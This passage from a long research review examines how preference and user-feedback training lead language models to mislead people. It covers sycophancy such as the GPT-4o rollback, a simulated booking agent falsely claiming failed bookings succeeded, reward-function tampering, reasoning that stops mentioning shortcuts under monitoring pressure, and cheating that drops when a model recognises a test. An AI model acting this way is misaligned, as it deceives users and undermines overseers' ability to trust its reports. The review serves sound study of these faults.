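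The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result, and they did not re-run that task. The critique therefore weakens the programming evidence less than the reading evidence, but the programming evidence depends on ten students and a reward that missed any error the two easiest tests did not catch.

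### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Llama 2 cannot process such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

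To find out how much the full stories mattered, the researchers restored the original restrictions but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must have caused this, but the researchers did not test them separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, more than their academic budget could easily cover.

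They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining errors were. A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become harder to spot. If people had accepted wrong answers in the repaired experiment at the rates Wen and colleagues measured, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the fall in wrong answers from 51% to 28% of the total would have reduced the wrong answers people accepted from about 24% to 20% of the total. Users would have been misled somewhat less often, but they would have caught a smaller share of the model's mistakes.

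The partly repaired version leaves a similar gap. Chandna and colleagues describe reward hacking as absent there, meaning that they did not see reward rise while accuracy fell. But people can be misled more often even when accuracy does not fall. In the original study, accuracy barely changed, yet the false positive rate rose by more than 20 points.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately left the story out of the reward model's inputs to imitate people who cannot check a long text in the time they have, and that they never instructed, fine-tuned or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They defend shortening the stories as common practice among developers who lack the computing power to train on long texts. They still call the deception unintended, but accept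 that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception. They also describe the work as a "model organism" study, in which researchers create a fault under controlled conditions to examine it.

The point about hurried raters has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes has to rely heavily on the argument. But evaluators can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit. These people also lacked access to the whole story, but Chandna and colleagues note that they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

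The raters' hurry also doesn't explain why the trained model saw only the opening of each story. The original paper said it studied misleading behaviour arising from "standard, innocuous practices", so its readers had no reason to think of the study as a model organism. A commenter on the forum noted that other papers had cited it as a natural example of such behaviour.

In the control experiment, where the reward was true correctness, the reading model became more accurate, presumably while seeing the same shortened stories. It could therefore learn something about which answers were right. This supports Wen and colleagues on one point, since the reward model's inability to judge correctness probably contributed to the main result along with the missing text.

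One explanation fits both sides' results. Training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate if the model can't work out the right answer, or if the reward doesn't favour right answers over plausible ones. If the model can find the answer and the reward model can check it, accuracy can improve a great deal. The theory of raters who see only part of the record also predicts that the result depends on what the judge can see.

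It is not known how often ordinary preference training meets the first condition. The rater who never opened the lease was in much the same position as the reward model without the story, as are many Chatbot Arena users. Developers of commercial models can afford to train on long texts, but they do not publish how often their raters or reward models lack what they need to judge an answer. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that models have learned to mislead people from users' ratings. But they doubt that the experiment measures how strong the effect is among paid annotators.

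A repetition of the human study with the repaired training would help, but nobody appears to have published one by December 2026.

### A judge with the whole question but less ability

A judge can have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) created this situation with mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. They mainly study a remedy in which a second AI criticises each answer, but their baseline without the critic is a newer and cleaner test of what happens when the judge is weak.

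Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and judged eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. The judge could solve about two-thirds of such problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

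Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised accuracy to 77.3%. Training with a flawed judge can therefore improve accuracy for a while, but a developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop.

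The gap here came from the judge's limited ability, not from missing information, since the judge was given the whole problem. But the judge was an AI that never changed, and human raters might become more suspicious as training goes on.

People learn to distrust a bad source, but not completely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants dealt repeatedly with an assistant that argued for wrong answers. They came to rate it as less reliable than a helpful one, at 2.5 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time in the final trial, significantly more often than chance. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had less opportunity to learn distrust, because they did not know which version of the model they were judging.

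### When persuasion is the goal

Wen and colleagues were aiming for correct answers, but their training produced persuasive ones. Other researchers have trained models to persuade and then measured how their accuracy changed. These experiments show the accuracy a model loses when it is rewarded for influencing people. They don't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect, because persuasion was the intended target.

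*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

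One of their methods closely resembles preference training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. They then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn (best-of-N selection), leaving the language model itself unchanged. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters.

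| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Selecting replies for their effect on opinion made the models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. The models became more accurate, but not noticeably more persuasive, when they imitated conversations that had persuaded people.

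Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute this to changes in post-training, but OpenAI has not published the details, so it is unclear whether preference training was responsible.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in a conversation, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. Falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making more claims, which fits the covariance formula, since it allows a trait to spread through its association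 with another.

The by-product can still be substantial. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which about 0.9 (16%) were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the average was 22.1 claims, of which about 6.6 (29.7%) were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants to pick out false claims, so their results do not show whether any given falsehood became harder to detect.

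### Mixed results on the training method

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared fine-tuning with preference training and found almost the reverse. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weakened refusals. It still declined to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy texts. They next fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, then applied a method closely related to DPO to pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. In the experiment, 835 people in the US read texts on ten political issues from one of these models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

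Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Preference training raised it only to 0.185. The published spreads imply that the added effect of preference training is between −0.05 and +0.06, so it is unlikely to be as large as the 0.076 gain from fine-tuning.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same arguments they had used for fine-tuning, so the model may have had little new to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of live conversations and applied it at every turn. Training on preference data about persuasion evidently does not always make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the texts or register their plan in advance.

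Researchers can apply much more optimization pressure when an AI model replaces the human audience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

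The average shift towards conviction rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor with a juror who began at 10%. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so the prosecutor could succeed honestly, but the reward did not favour honest argument over invention.

The invented claims became more obvious as training went on. Wei and colleagues showed invented claims from different points in training to the same checkpoint of the prosecutor model and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. It mistook fewer of the later inventions for real evidence. But later checkpoints of the prosecutor were worse at recognising inventions, which suggests that some inventions came from confusion and not deliberate deceit.

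By contrast, the errors in Wen and colleagues' study became harder for people to catch. The difference may lie in the judge, because crude inventions were enough to persuade the AI juror and so training did not favor subtler ones. Increasing the pressure on a model to persuade can therefore produce more falsehoods without making each one harder to detect.

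## Training on users' own ratings, in experiments and in released products

Chatbot users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some developers now train on these ratings as well as on annotators' comparisons. The ratings are free to the developer and come from the people the product is meant to serve.

### How users differ from paid annotators

A user usually reacts to a single answer to their own request, within seconds and without guidelines, unlike an annotator comparing two answers. A tenant who asks for a summary of her lease might give it a thumbs-up the day she reads it and discover a mistake about the notice period only when she moves out, but her original rating stays in the data.

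Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns from a small and unusual part of its conversations.

A user's messages can also show the model what kind of person is rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

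Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more than independent raters do, which would make models trained on their ratings more sycophantic. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who share a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, while everyone else does so 40% of the time. If one annotator in five shares the misconception, annotators choose the agreeing answer in 46% of comparisons, and the reward model slightly favours correction. But users who state the misconception in their prompts all hold it, so they choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.85 under the Bradley–Terry model.

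The main experiments by Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, because they do not compare the two kinds of rater. A direct test would have the same people rate answers to their own questions and to strangers' questions on the same topics.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million exchanges to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B with three rewards: the heart prediction, a helpfulness score learned from annotators' comparisons, and a safety score. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users of the live chatbot to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

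| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare even after the 28% increase, which raised them from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

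The paper reports the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but the difference in scores is more informative than the percentage because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. Training on users' reactions therefore moved the model somewhat away from what annotators preferred.

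The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still talking.

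Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the middle version, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Someone reading a single conversation would notice a string of farewells, but would have to count questions across conversations to detect the drop.

Since the versions differed only in one weight and users were randomly assigned to them, the results are strong evidence that training on users' reactions caused the changes. They are weaker evidence about faults that users miss. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy, but Han and colleagues did not report whether accuracy fell, and they did not measure sycophancy.

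### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Testing whether a chatbot learns to exploit vulnerable people would be unethical with real users, so Williams and colleagues simulated the users with language models. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. They trained it repeatedly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a relative of DPO that accepts ratings of single answers. The scenarios were of four kinds:

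- In therapy-like conversations, users were tempted by something harmful and rewarded encouragement.
- When a ticket booking failed, users disliked hearing about the error and could not see whether the booking had gone through.
- Users who were unsure about doing something harmful gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it.
- Users who asked political questions rewarded agreement with their views.

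Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four within a few rounds of training. In the booking scenarios, for example, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Problematic behaviour also increased greatly in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The model received a short description of each user, which implied that the exploitable ones were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not reveal that the users were gullible.

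Ordinary evaluations missed the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, training did not change the model's scores on a toxicity test or on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Even when every user was exploitable, the scores often stayed the same. This is probably because the tests lack the cues that prompted the harmful answers. Yet the answers were not subtle, and an AI judge could recognise them in the therapy and political scenarios. A developer who relies on average scores can therefore miss a fault that is obvious in the conversations where it occurs.

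Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced harmful behaviour. But in the booking scenarios, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenarios, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

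These results depend on the design of the simulated users. The researchers instructed the exploitable users to reward harmful answers and gave the model a way to recognise those users. The experiment shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real users rate answers this way. Williams and colleagues call the third kind of scenario unrealistic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

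On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds an inside account, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

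The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results generally looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

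The May account says that some of OpenAI's own testers felt the model was slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees described stronger objections to the Times. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the model's over-the-top validation and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. Its launch process had no sycophancy test, although Perez and colleagues had published one in 2022.

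Complaints began immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

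OpenAI's two accounts describe what happened with more certainty than why it happened:

| Subject | What OpenAI reports | What OpenAI infers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The update added a reward based on users' ratings | Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy |
| Users' ratings | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong | The ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift |
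| Memory | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | No conclusion about a broad effect, for lack of evidence |
| Testing | Users liked the update, and no launch test tracked sycophancy | The testers' unease was an early sign of the problem |

In its April account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise write that OpenAI's teams found the cause was the weight given to exchanges users had liked. In its May account, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that each of the changes may have contributed. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the update or compares it with a version trained without the new reward. That comparison would show how much the users' ratings mattered.

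The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and may also have been sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he was including the March version. If the new reward first appeared in April, it cannot explain sycophancy in March. But the April account also describes users' ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

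Many users recognised the flattery within days, so it was not a hidden trait. Yet users had preferred the update in A/B tests. The people who complained may have had different tastes from most users. Or people may enjoy being praised once, and grow suspicious only when they see that everyone gets the same praise. OpenAI does not say in its accounts which explanation is right.

The incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's tests and reach the public, but not how often this happens. Conspicuous faults also tend to be the ones that come to light. OpenAI left the March version in use for weeks and later returned to it. A subtler increase in deference might never have become news.

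In the most serious reports, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These people may resemble the vulnerable minority in Williams and colleagues' simulation, but the reporting does not show that training on ratings taught ChatGPT to treat them differently from other users.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

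Later figures suggest that sycophancy fell. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on test conversations designed to invite sycophancy, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In a preliminary measurement on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users with GPT-5. Many things changed between the models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any change in how ratings were used. They also cover only what OpenAI counted as sycophancy.

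A further update in October 2025 reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, according to OpenAI, but that figure concerns how ChatGPT handles distress.

Users' preferences continued to influence the product. The system that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question learns partly from how often users prefer each response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets customers choose the chatbot's personality, including a "friendly" one.

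### A version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena

Also in April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high rank on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. A special version of Llama 4 Maverick had earned the rank. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena, which runs the site, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the statement, LMArena does not say whose preferences Meta used in training.

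The special version ranked second. The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder notes that many models' scores differ only marginally, so the gap between the two versions may be smaller than their ranks suggest. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons between the special version and its rivals. In these, the special version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, and they often used emoticons.

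To see how much such features help a model, the site's operators can adjust its rankings for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for length and formatting by adding them to the usual comparison of two models:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (weight × difference in each style feature)

If A's style adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning, A will beat an equally strong model 57% of the time. The adjusted ranking uses only the models' strengths, so those extra wins don't raise A's rank.

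With this adjustment, the special version of Maverick fell from second to fifth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for tone and emojis. The special version again ranked lower than it did without adjustment, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but much of that advantage seems to have come from their length or from the models that wrote them. In the regression, which also accounts for other style features and for which models were competing, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.03 and a neutral one −0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. These weights depend on how each feature is scaled, so the comparison is rough. The number of emojis had almost no effect.

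Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the special version's success, since it still ranked fifth after the adjustment, far above the standard version's unadjusted rank. Voters may have liked its tone, or some of its answers may have been better. LMArena warns that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with quality. Adjusting for length can also remove credit for useful detail. The rankings don't show whether the special version made more errors that voters missed.

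Developers can also raise a model's rank by testing many versions and publishing only the best, which is a form of best-of-N selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study that LMArena disputed, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

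In Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top of the arena, and that the released model was not tuned this way. He added that optimizing too much for the arena had misled Meta, because it had not produced the most use or the best feedback in Meta's own chatbot. He had an obvious interest in playing down a poor rank. But if he is right, arena visitors and users of Meta's chatbot reward different things, even though both groups rate answers to their own questions.

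## Whether correcting the visible form changes the hidden one

Once OpenAI knew that GPT-4o flattered its users, it could train later models not to. Developers can do this with any fault they have noticed, and the score for that fault usually improves. Related faults that nobody flagged may improve too, stay the same or get worse.

Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers study it because code is easier to check than advice. The judge is usually a program or an AI monitor, so these experiments show how corrections spread through a model but little about human raters.

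### Training away the milder fault

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of artificial tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. The resulting model occasionally rewrote its own reward function, which it had never been trained to do. Retraining it to behave well in the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the tasks did not prevent the tampering either.

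The retraining thus also reduced tampering, a more serious fault than the ones it targeted, which suggests that the faults had something in common. But the tasks were artificial, and tampering was rare even before the retraining.

More recent work supports the link between mild and serious faults. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model called Hacker-Opus on tasks it could cheat on. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents with AI agents.

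### Good behaviour in chat, misbehaviour elsewhere

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used preference training itself to try to correct a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. After training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it acts over many steps.

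The training covered chat, and the remaining misbehaviour appeared in a different kind of task. As with dialect bias, the cause may have been missing prompts. The result looks like the split between visible and hidden traits, but it could have occurred without raters overlooking anything.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this pattern under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code nobody had asked for. Such training is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They also trained on ordinary, well-behaved chat examples, either mixed in with the insecure code or added afterwards. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as code. All of the training was supervised fine-tuning, not preference training.

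| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

In the mixed runs, a developer who tested only plain questions would have missed nearly all the misbehaviour. When the chat examples came afterwards, the model still misbehaved about ten times as often in code format as on plain questions, a gap that Dubiński and colleagues stress. Yet the code-format rate was 0.41%, a small fraction of the rates in the mixed runs. The comparison is loose because the training differed, but it suggests that later chat training removed most of the misbehaviour even in a format quite unlike chat.

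Mixing may work worse because the model can learn a separate behavior for each kind of example. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% that were for fish contained poison and the rest were safe. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Preference data could contain a similar boundary. If raters catch invented facts in short answers but miss them in long ones, a model could learn to be accurate only in short ones. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

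The wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to correct does not always develop. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated their experiments with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but misbehaved badly in only some of the other tests.

### Pressure on the model's account of its shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a sign of the fault: the model's written reasoning, which it produces before an answer. The run did not use human preference training.

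According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts, though it used far fewer of the usual words for them.

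Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The comparison does not show that the pressure caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can increase cheating without that pressure.

Developers can limit the pressure that training puts on a model's reasoning. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes training against scheming in which the reinforcement learning stage rewards only outcomes, so that the model does not learn to trick a grader of its reasoning. The earlier supervised stage still puts some pressure on the reasoning.

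Avoiding direct pressure on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it honest. In the open-model study of reward hacking, adding the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model led models to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task. The penalty was also associated with less misbehaviour in other tests.

Raters generally judge answers rather than reasoning, but they can discourage an admission in much the same way. Customers' ratings did this in the simulated shop.

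### Less cheating, similar overclaiming

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

An outside test suggests that subtler faults may not have improved as much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most tasks. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

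Some of the improvement may also depend on the model recognising a test. In one task, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same description barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It is also unclear what caused the difference between the models. Anthropic may have trained against obvious cheating and left overclaiming alone, or it may have trained against both and succeeded only with the first.

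### Toxicity that training bypassed

Even when bad answers become rare everywhere, the model may keep the mechanisms that produce them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such mechanisms in GPT-2 medium, a small base model. They first used DPO to make it less toxic. A program generated the training pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, so no human rater chose between them. On 1,199 prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

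In the parts of the network that the researchers studied, each layer adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to its representation of the text:

layer's contribution = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are fixed after training, while the weights m depend on the text so far. Some vectors make insults and swear words more likely. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged but lowered their weights on the provoking prompts. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the representation of the text so that it activated these vectors less strongly.

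Lee and colleagues then made seven of the toxic vectors easier to trigger. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about the same as before DPO. They conclude that training had bypassed the capacity for toxic text rather than erased it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect this account explains in GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely tied to toxicity to their post-DPO averages and left everything else unchanged. If lower activity in these neurons were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

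| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall explained by 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts spread across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity, while the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues then copied the shifts of all the neurons that contributed less. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

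These results challenge the idea that a few neurons account for the improvement. They are still consistent with the capacity for toxicity surviving, because the stored vectors hardly changed in any of the four models. It is less clear whether a small adjustment would restore toxicity in the newer models, because the successful reversal was in GPT-2, where the toxic neurons mattered most.

The experiments show that toxic language, one of the easiest faults to notice, can become much rarer without the model losing the ability to produce it. They do not show that a subtler form of toxicity survived in the model's ordinary answers. A surviving capacity differs from a hidden trait because it does not appear in answers until an unusual prompt or further training revives it.

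### Style and honesty inside a model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, asked which internal features preference training relies on. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with a short description, such as flattery or code syntax. They left the Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small add-on to turn these features up or down to fit a public preference dataset.

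The add-on relied mostly on style. In the 2-billion-parameter model, formatting and punctuation features rose from 19% to about 50% of active features, while ethics, safety and honesty features fell from 23% to about 13%. When the researchers switched off the add-on's changes to style features, the training loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the preferences) rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features raised the loss only to 2.63. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, though the difference was smaller.

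The ethics group's share fell partly because style took a larger share, which left less for all other features. If no feature belongs to both the style and ethics groups, features other than style lost an average of about 37% of their share in the smaller model, compared with 44% for the ethics group. In the larger model, the figures were about 34% and 54%.

The add-on did not make the models less truthful, either. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose slightly. But it badly damaged their mathematics, cutting the larger model's score from 76% to zero, so it is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary preference training. The loss figures are better evidence that this dataset mainly rewarded presentation. Training that mainly rewards presentation is unlikely to correct a fault that leaves the presentation intact.

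### Agreement and praise

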